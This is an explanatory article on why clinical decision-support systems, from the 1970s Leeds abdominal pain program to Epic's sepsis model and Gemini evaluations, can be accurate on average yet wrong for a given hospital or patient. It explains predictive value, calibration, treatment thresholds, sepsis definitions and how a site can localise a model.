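# When a medical AI system that is accurate on average is wrong for one hospital or one patient

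## Why average accuracy does not settle a single decision

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a risk score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Some systems apply a few written rules. Others are statistical models that turn a patient's findings into a probability, and the newest are large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose. Developers and hospitals usually judge these systems by their accuracy over many patients, often from several hospitals. But a clinician uses each recommendation for one patient, at one site (a single hospital or clinic), under a local protocol. The protocol is the site's written rules for care, such as its antibiotic guide, referral criteria or list of stocked drugs. A system that is accurate on average can still give the wrong advice for that patient, site or protocol, and this problem is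 about as old as the software.

### The Leeds abdominal pain program

In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to help doctors diagnose acute abdominal pain. A doctor filled in a form with about 36 items, such as the patient's age, where the pain began and whether the abdomen was tender. The program then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses from how common it was among patients who arrived with such pain and how often each finding occurred with it. Both sets of numbers came from patient records. In a trial on 304 patients in Leeds, published in 1972, the program's leading diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient.

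Other hospitals did not get the same results. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) collected the tests of the program and measured how well it identified appendicitis, the diagnosis that most often calls for an urgent operation.

| Year | Who tested the program, and where | Appendicitis cases it identified | Other patients it correctly classed as not having appendicitis |
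|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Developers, Leeds | 84 of 85 (99%) | 208 of 217 (96%) |
| 1976 | Developers, another centre | 31 of 34 (91%) | 69 of 70 (99%) |
| 1980 | Developers, another centre | 83 of 102 (81%) | 164 of 211 (78%) |
| 1987 | Independent evaluators, another centre | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 1992 | Independent evaluators, another centre | 82 of 130 (63%) | 1,757 of 1,855 (95%) |
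| 1993 | Independent evaluators, another centre | 111 of 211 (53%) | 938 of 1,043 (90%) |

Some of these studies are small, especially the 1987 one, but the decline is too large and too steady to be due to chance. It also extended beyond Leeds. Liu and colleagues compared diagnostic odds ratios, which rise as a test gets better at separating sick patients from healthy ones, across 30 studies of abdominal pain tools. The ratio was about eight times as high for tools tested in the centre that built them as for tools tested elsewhere, though the estimate is imprecise and the true factor could be as low as three. The reviewers suggest several possible reasons, including a different mix of patients, less objective evaluation by developers, and models fitted too closely to the data used to build them.

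Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, adds two reasons that concern the sites. Where family doctors follow a different referral policy, the hospital sees a different mix of diseases, and the program's starting probabilities are wrong. Doctors at different sites also understood terms on the form differently, so the same word could stand for different findings. Hasman thought this could make the program dangerous to use, and notes that sites needed a lot of extra work, including training for clinicians, before they could use it well.

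A larger collection of patients did not restore the Leeds figures. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, ran the program at eight British centres, by then with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases for which doctors used it and learned the final diagnosis. One difference was that more junior doctors examined the patients, whereas registrars had done so in the original trial. Even so, the first doctor's diagnosis was right 65.3% of the time after the program arrived, up from 45.6% before. Part of that gain came from the paper form. At centres that assessed the form separately, initial accuracy was 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and computer together. A program can therefore be much less accurate than its first trial suggested and still help inexperienced doctors.

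*How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reports the opposite result for another program that used Bayes' rule, tested on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, while the clinicians' accuracy stayed at 65%.

### How a hospital disappears into an average

Suppose ten hospitals use the same system. Nine of them each make 10,000 decisions with its help, and 92% of those decisions are correct. The tenth, a small hospital, makes 1,000 decisions, of which 70% are correct. Over all ten hospitals, 83,500 of 91,000 decisions are correct, or 91.8%. Nearly one decision in three is wrong at the tenth hospital, but this lowers the overall figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If all 1,000 of its decisions had been wrong, the overall figure would still be 91.0%.

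Giving each hospital equal weight helps only a little, because the average falls to 89.8% but doesn't show which hospital has the problem. Reporting accuracy separately for each hospital would identify it, but the figures for small hospitals are imprecise. An observed accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about three percentage points with 1,000 decisions and about thirteen with 50.

Within a hospital, the system can also perform poorly for a group of patients who make up 1% of admissions, such as people with an uncommon combination of illnesses, without visibly changing the hospital's average accuracy.

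### What the accuracy measures count

Overall accuracy can also hide missed cases, as it did in the 1992 test of the Leeds program. Only 130 of the 1,985 patients had appendicitis. In judging whether a patient had appendicitis, the program was right for 92.6% of patients and the unaided doctors for 91.1%, yet the doctors found 103 of the 130 cases and the program only 82. A program that answered "no appendicitis" for everybody would have been right for 93.5% of patients, more than either, but would have found no cases. For this reason, Liu and colleagues excluded studies that reported only overall accuracy.

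They asked instead for two separate figures, shown in the two right-hand columns of the table above. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. A sensitive system helps rule out a disease because it misses few cases, and a specific one helps confirm a disease because it raises few false alarms.

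A doctor who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is at the site. Suppose a system has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of a site's 1,000 patients have the condition. The system flags 80 of the 100 patients who have it and 90 of the 900 who do not, so 80 of 170 alerts are correct, or 47%. At a second site with 1,000 patients, where only 2% have the condition, the system has the same sensitivity and specificity but flags 16 of the 20 patients with the condition and 98 of the 980 without it, so 16 of 114 alerts are correct, or 14%.

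Differences of this size are common in medicine. Liu and colleagues estimated the risk of a serious cause of acute abdominal pain at roughly 0.1% among people in the community, 1% among those who see a family doctor and 10% among those in a hospital emergency department or ward. The alert just described would have a positive predictive value below 1% in the community, about 7% at the family doctor's and 47% in hospital. In the real tests of the Leeds program, 90% of its appendicitis diagnoses were correct in 1972 and 46% in 1992. Part of that drop came from missed cases. But even with the program's original sensitivity and specificity, only about 63% of its appendicitis diagnoses would have been correct in the 1992 patients, because fewer of them had appendicitis.

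Many systems produce a score or a probability instead of a yes or no. Their performance is usually measured by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One appendicitis tool in the review reached 0.81, as did unaided doctors. AUROC depends only on how a system ranks patients. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor would see "10%" for a patient whose risk was 20%.

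Measuring *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, would reveal such an error. If a system is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the outcome. A system that is well calibrated at the hospitals where its developers fitted it can be poorly calibrated at a hospital where the disease is rarer. But calibration is still a property of groups. If a system gives 200 patients a 10% risk, 100 of them might share a feature that the system ignores and have a true risk of 15%, while the other 100 have a risk of 5%, so the prediction would be correct for the group as a whole but wrong for each patient.

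### From a risk to a decision

Somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the score or risk above which the system alerts or a doctor gives treatment. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who have the condition but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. The right choice depends on how harmful missed cases and false alarms are.

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it and H the harm of treating a patient who does not, both on the same scale. Treatment then brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when

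p × B > (1 − p) × H,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > H / (H + B).

The treatment threshold is the risk of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. It equals H/(H+B), where H is the harm of treating a patient without the disease and B is the benefit of treating a patient who has it. If the ratio of H to B is 1:9 at one hospital, the threshold there is 1/(1+9), or 10%. If the ratio is 1:4 at another, the threshold is 1/(1+4), or 20%. A patient with a 15% risk should therefore be treated at the first hospital but not at the second. Among 100 such patients, 15 have the disease. Treating all 100 at the first hospital yields 15 × 9 = 135 units of benefit and 85 of harm. At the second, it yields only 15 × 4 = 60 units of benefit and the same 85 of harm.

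The ratio can differ between hospitals. Treatment at one of them may require a long transfer or take up the last intensive-care bed, which raises H. Or its staff may be able to watch an untreated patient closely and start treatment a few hours later with little loss, which lowers B. Neither hospital is making a mistake, and if the patient's risk really is 15%, a more accurate model would not lead them to the same decision.

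Doctors apply such thresholds whether or not they write them down. According to Liu and colleagues, British family doctors tend to refer a patient to hospital when they suspect at least a 10% chance of appendicitis or another condition that needs urgent surgery. At 2% or 3%, with mild symptoms, it is appropriate to wait a day or two. Under the formula, a 10% threshold means that the benefit of sending a sick patient to hospital is about nine times the harm of sending a well one. A developer who ships an alert with one fixed threshold sets such a ratio for every customer, often without stating it.

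The formula is simplified: it assumes one treatment, given or withheld, and values for H and B that people can agree on. These values also differ between patients at the same hospital. An operation may be much riskier for a frail patient than for a healthy adult, and some patients would accept a lot of risk to avoid surgery.

### Three sources of error

A system with good average results can go wrong at a site for three broad reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

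*The site's patients or data differ from those the developers used.* The disease may be rarer, the patients older, or the staff may record findings differently, as when doctors using the Leeds program understood its terms differently. The risk estimate itself is then wrong. This can happen with any model that one supplier sells to many hospitals, such as the sepsis alert from the American records company Epic. A site can check for the problem through local validation, which means testing the system on its own patients before or during use. If the system performs poorly, the site can recalibrate or retrain the model.

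*The site's protocol or resources differ.* The risk estimate can be accurate and the advice still wrong, because the site uses a different threshold, lacks the recommended scanner or drug, or has local reasons to prefer a different first choice, as when antibiotic guides follow local resistance patterns. The system needs the site's own threshold or documents, and more training data from other hospitals will not help.

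*The system lacks or misuses a fact about the patient.* An allergy may appear only in a letter from another hospital, or the patient may have mentioned it to a nurse but nobody entered it in the record. The model may also misinterpret a fact that is in the record. A site with ordinary patients and an ordinary protocol is no safer from this than any other. Sometimes the only remedy is for a clinician to override the system's recommendation.

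Localisation means changing a system for a site, whether by moving its threshold, recalibrating it, retraining it or giving it local documents. It deals mainly with differences in patients, data, protocols and resources, and helps much less with the missing allergy. In practice, the sources of error also overlap. A doctor who uses "tenderness" in an unusual sense creates both a difference in the site's data and a false fact about one patient. Nobody can tell the cause from a poor accuracy figure either. The fall in the Leeds program's sensitivity could reflect a change in patients, in how findings were recorded, or in both.

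### Hard constraints and defaults

Some rules in a local protocol are much stricter than others. A *hard constraint* is a rule the system must never break, such as not recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. Most of a protocol consists of defaults, such as the usual first-choice antibiotic, the usual starting dose or the usual clinic for a referral. A default suits most patients at the site, and clinicians may depart from it when they have a reason. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, Google Research, 2026) mentions several illnesses at once, the patient's preferences and local constraints as common and sound reasons to do so.

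Designers can make a rule too weak or too strict. A model that treats an allergy as one consideration among many may let other features of the case outweigh it. If the first-choice antibiotic is a hard constraint, the system will keep recommending it to a patient who has already taken it without getting better.

An evaluation also has to separate defaults from hard constraints. Bergamaschi and colleagues graded treatment plans on a four-point scale. A plan gets the top mark if it follows the guidance or makes an equivalent choice, such as another drug of the same class. Leaving out routine monitoring is a minor deviation, while a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening illness is a major one. They tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 3,200 written cases. Without any aids, the models earned the top mark on 72% to 83% of their plans, depending on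 the model, and major deviations stayed under 1% in every set-up. That is a respectable result for defaults but less comforting for hard constraints, because the reported rates of 0.18% to 0.87% would mean 18 to 87 major deviations in 10,000 decisions if real patients resembled the written cases. A designer can reduce the risk by adding a separate check after the model that blocks any forbidden drug, whatever the model's reasoning, though the check can fail if the patient's allergy list is wrong or incomplete.

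### Contextual errors and models that adjust to their setting

The failures that matter most in individual cases are often hard to spot, because the advice sounds right. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls them contextual errors: answers that are plausible in general but miss a fact about the patient or the place that changes what should be done. (*Nature Medicine* published the article in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.) In one of its invented cases, a patient who has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms. The standard response is a reminder to book the appointment. But the patient may live far from the clinic, have no transport or childcare, or be unable to take time off work, in which case the reminder is medically correct but achieves nothing.

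Li and colleagues doubt that developers can solve this by retraining a model for each hospital, specialty and population. Retraining needs carefully prepared local data, it can make a model worse at other tasks, and privacy concerns often prevent hospitals from sharing models they have trained on patient records. Li and colleagues instead propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning as it answers, without changing its internal parameters. The model might work from the hospital's guidelines, rely on laboratory values where no scan is available, or ask the user for a missing detail before answering.

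Another case from Li and colleagues shows that adjusting to context is not always an improvement. An international team builds a score for how well an organ is working. Li and colleagues count it as an error if patients with similar clinical profiles get different scores only because of where they live. But adjusting the score for regional disease rates and health-care constraints, as they propose, will also give similar patients different scores in different regions. The treatment threshold helps to separate justified differences from errors. A region's disease rate can legitimately change p, the probability that this patient is ill, and its resources can change H and B. A difference in advice that cannot be traced to p, H or B has no such justification.

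The article is a perspective and reports no experiment, so its claim that only context-switching models can scale to the complexity of practice is a forecast. Li and colleagues suggest testing models with benchmarks that contain unfamiliar combinations of data, against standards written with local experts, and by practical measures such as whether patients reach the right specialist and keep the appointment.

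Direct evidence on this idea is recent and partial. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues, in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the bowel-cancer screening advice appropriate to the user's country. Bergamaschi and colleagues ran a much more systematic test of whether models adjust to location. They compared the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work, and found points on which the recommendations differ. From these they generated 731 cases, each in an American and an international version with its own correct answer. The models were given the region and had to answer accordingly.

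Without further help, the seven Gemini models followed the American guidance more often than the international guidance, by 11.1 percentage points on average. Some answers were clear contextual errors, in which a model used British terms, such as a 999 ambulance transfer, but applied diagnostic or treatment criteria more typical of the United States. Web search raised adherence on the international cases by 4.2 points, while supplying the right regional edition of the guidance raised it by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and cut the gap between the regions to 5.4 points.

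So part of what Li and colleagues propose works, since a model can change its advice without retraining when it receives the right document. But even when given the international guidance, the model still departed from it in nearly a quarter of cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues say this is partly because it is hard to find the rule for one patient in a full-length guideline. In their main set of cases, short excerpts consistently worked better than whole documents.

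The test used written cases chosen because guidance differs, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday practice. A Gemini model did the grading, although it agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of a sample of 200 plans. A region is also a much coarser unit than a hospital, and the models never had to account for a ward's stock list or a shortage of beds. Still, when the researchers supplied the wrong region's edition or an outdated one, every model did worse than it had with no guidance at all, which is directly relevant to any site that plans to load its own protocols into such a system.

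## One sepsis alert at many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients are more likely to survive if doctors start antibiotics and fluids early, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients without sepsis. Many hospitals therefore use software to help detect it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplies with its electronic patient records, is one of the most widely used systems. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and clinicians see an alert when the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals run it, and researchers have tested it on far more patients than the Leeds program's data covered.

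### Version 1: one model for every customer

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which gives each finding in the record a fixed weight and turns the total into a score. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health care organisations, and every customer received the same weights. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

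In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a much lower figure, an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 cases of sepsis in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

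An Epic spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, objected that the researchers had left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that "casts a wide net". The spokesperson also described the 183 patients as people whom doctors might otherwise have missed, but there were 38 alerts for every such patient. The objection about fine-tuning is reasonable, and Epic later built fine-tuning into version 2. The objection about the threshold is weaker. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes that Epic itself suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then have missed more. Changing the threshold also doesn't change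 the AUROC.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers used different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of those researchers, explains the difference in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

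Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score up to different points in the stay. It was 0.87 when they included all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 when they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded every score that came after a clinician had first ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. Prediction would be harder for any model early in a stay, because the record contains fewer results, but that is also when an alert is most useful. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis gains little from an alert triggered partly by that order.

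A research letter published in 2023 extended the testing to nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This would explain why the AUROC is lower at hospitals where sepsis is more common, even though the measure does not depend directly on how common a condition is. At a small community hospital, most patients without sepsis look fairly well, so a model can easily rank them below those who have it. At a cancer centre, many patients without sepsis also have fevers, low blood pressure or abnormal blood counts.

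Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%. At the other seven, where rates ranged from 4.0% to 8.2%, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 and had little relation to the sepsis rate. The explanation therefore fits the gap between those two hospitals and the rest better than it fits the differences among the other seven. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or other illnesses.

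Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 99.7%. Chance plays almost no part in samples this large, so the high figure is partly to be expected, and the range from 0.54 to 0.72 is more informative. Only one of the nine hospitals came within 0.03 of the pooled AUROC. The two Michigan studies cover the same hospital over overlapping periods, so the eleven results come from ten hospitals. For Epic's other prediction tools with more than one study, the pooled AUROC ranged from about 0.6 for the missed-appointment tool to 0.79 for the tool that identifies patients whose condition is getting worse. The 0.79 closely matched Epic's own figure, but the tools for readmission and end-of-life care, like the sepsis model, did worse than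 Epic had reported.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's reply that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has localisation built in. All eleven sepsis results do concern version 1, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

### Version 2 at four health systems

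Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of weights, and a site can retrain it on its own past patients before switching it on. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had retrained the model and was already using its alerts. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

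| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic | One academic | Six academic and community | One safety-net |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
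| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 performed better at every site than version 1, which the researchers ran in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also did not depend on clinicians noticing the problem first. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

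The model's performance still varied between sites after retraining. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites, and results at the four health systems fell both above and below that range. The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most patients with sepsis already had it in the emergency department, and worst at the two academic hospitals, where more cases developed during the stay. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis acquired in hospital is more complex and harder to predict, which resembles the explanation for version 1's uneven results at the nine hospitals. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of alerts were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

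The warning times are medians for the patients the model caught, and individual times vary widely. In Oregon, a quarter of these patients met the criteria within 1.3 hours of the alert. The article is also slightly inconsistent about lead times, and its discussion gives a range of 1.5 to 9.1 hours in one place. The median warning was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours when measured to the moment clinicians first acted on a possible case.

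Hospitals also differ in how fast their laboratories work. In the first hour, the model cannot produce a reliable score without a complete blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, the share of cases detected at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added nothing, but a hospital needs to include them to know how many cases the software will detect.

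The study has another weakness that is hard to avoid once an alert is in use. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis includes these orders. Some alerts may therefore have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, which suggests that the effect was small.

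### How many alerts for each case

The positive predictive values in the table count only the first time a patient's score crosses the threshold. On that basis, clinicians would assess four to eight patients for each case of sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. When Wong and colleagues treated every high score as an alert and counted it as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours greatly reduced the total in their simulation, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

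Silencing alerts can also do harm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 scored live patients without showing clinicians the results. When judged once per hospitalisation, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct. When judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an average AUROC of 0.62, and only 4% of its alerts were correct. When the researchers also silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think that early false alerts suppressed later ones, which would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

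Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method, which judges each stay by its highest score, overstates the model's accuracy. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours and those with sepsis for 6.8 days, so there was often little time for a false alarm about a patient without sepsis. Their own hourly method also depends on choices, such as the eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues used a different calculation based on individual scores and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. A hospital should use the count that matches what its staff will experience. The figures per stay are relevant if a nurse puts a patient on a watchlist after the first alert, but the hospital needs the figures per alert if every alert interrupts somebody.

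None of this shows whether patients do better. Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths, and the evidence for version 1 is limited. One hospital study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alert was introduced, but it compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify cases. Staff who look harder for sepsis also record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

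### What happens when a site copies a threshold

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, because patients whose highest score was between 14 and 36 would not have triggered an alert. If Emory had used Michigan's, it would have caught more than 60%, but it would also have falsely flagged more patients than it did at 37, when it flagged 6% of those without sepsis. Michigan's mistake would be harder to notice, because staff see false alarms but not missing alerts.

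A compromise threshold does not solve the problem. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation. That threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases at the Boston hospitals, which had not retrained the model. It would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more at the other three health systems.

The numbers differ so much partly because retraining gives each site its own model, so a score of 20 at Michigan and a score of 20 at Emory come from different calculations. Differences in patients also matter, even when the software is identical. Patel and colleagues describe two studies of Epic's end-of-life index, both using a threshold of 45. The index identified 63% of those who died among patients with metastatic cancer, but only 23% among people over 65 in general.

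Hospitals can share the reasoning behind an alert threshold. Two hospitals might agree that they want to catch 60% of sepsis cases, or that they can handle at most five alerts for each correct one. Each then has to find the score that meets that goal with its own patients.

### What counts as a case of sepsis

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers and public bodies have written several definitions that a computer can apply to patient records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them using 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Version 2 was running silently there, and all three comparisons used the same patients, scores and software.

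The first definition, Sepsis-3, requires failing organs and a suspected infection, which the computer identifies from orders for cultures and antibiotics. SEP-1 requires organ damage and at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever and a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event requires a longer course of antibiotics, which excludes patients whose doctors suspected an infection but soon changed their minds.

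| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Official reporting of hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance by the CDC | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

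Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four health systems. The model ranked patients most accurately under SEP-1, but its alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition classifies more than twice as many patients as septic. The AUROC was high under SEP-1 probably because the pulse, temperature and laboratory results that make a patient a SEP-1 case are the kind of data the model uses for its score.

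A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can say how accurate the system is. For example, a doctor may suspect an infection in a patient with failing kidneys, take a culture, start antibiotics, and stop them after two days when another cause turns up. An alert about this patient can be correct under Sepsis-3 and a false alarm under the Adult Sepsis Event. The definition also sets the time when sepsis begins, which determines which alerts came early enough to count. If the hospital calculates all three figures before picking one, it can report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same software.

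The choice of definition should depend on the alert's purpose. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality scores has a reason to test against SEP-1. A hospital that wants doctors to start treatment sooner should pay most attention to the alert's scores from before doctors suspected sepsis, whichever definition it uses. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate test, a common early step when a doctor suspects sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is still much better than the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for version 1 in a similar test.

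Studies that use the same named definition of sepsis may also apply it differently. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both used Sepsis-3, but Wong's team measured organ failure with the full scoring system and Tuttle's team used a shorter bedside version. A site that wants to compare its results with published ones needs to know the exact rules each study used.

### How a site can localise the model

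The easiest way to localise the model is to move its alert threshold. The site runs the model silently, waits to see which patients develop sepsis, and calculates the sensitivity and positive predictive value at each possible threshold. The main requirement is enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points, a site needs about 370 patients with sepsis. If 3% of its patients develop sepsis, it must follow about 12,000 encounters.

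One threshold may not suit the whole hospital. Across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. The model caught 82% of cases at that threshold, and 11% of alerts were correct. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, where the model caught 69% of cases and about 20% of alerts were correct. Even at that threshold, more than a third of these patients would have triggered an alert.

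*Recalibration* changes the predicted risks themselves so that they match what happens at the site. It starts from the logit, the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A risk of 50% has a logit of 0, lower risks have negative logits, and higher risks have positive ones. The site then calculates a new risk p' from the old risk p:

logit(p') = a + b·logit(p).

The number a moves all the risks up or down. The number b stretches them apart if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is between 0 and 1. The hospital estimates both by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients, with logit(p) as the only input and sepsis as the outcome. If it finds a = −0.7 and b = 0.8, the original risks were mostly too high and also too extreme.

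| Original risk, p | logit(p) | −0.7 + 0.8·logit(p) | New risk, p' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | −3.81 | 2.2% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.46 | 7.9% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.41 | 60% |

If doctors at this hospital act on any recalibrated risk above 10%, only patients with an original risk above 13.3% qualify. For a simple alert, recalibration therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold from 10% to 13.3%. Recalibration is more useful when clinicians see the number itself and weigh it against the risks of treating a particular patient. A doctor who read the Epic score as a percentage, for example, would overestimate the danger. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and in their data fewer than half of alerts were correct even at very high thresholds.

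Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs much less data than building a model, but the hospital still needs reliable records of who developed sepsis. As long as b is positive, recalibration leaves the order of patients unchanged and so does not change the AUROC. If a model gives high scores to cancer patients because their blood counts are always abnormal, recalibration can lower all high scores together, but it cannot move those patients below others who do have sepsis.

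A site has to *retrain* the model to change the order. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the type of model, its inputs and its technical settings. Local staff matched each input to the right field in their records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. They tested it on patients from 2024, who were not in the training data, before deciding whether to show the scores to clinicians.

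Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters, which is a lot for a small hospital. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, with 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3. At that rate, the two together would need about 17 months to reach Epic's minimum, and would then have only about 320 cases. Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by training one model for the whole system. A large hospital's data could dominate such a model, but its AUROC was nearly the same at the academic hospitals (0.88), the community hospitals (0.90) and the two smallest (0.89).

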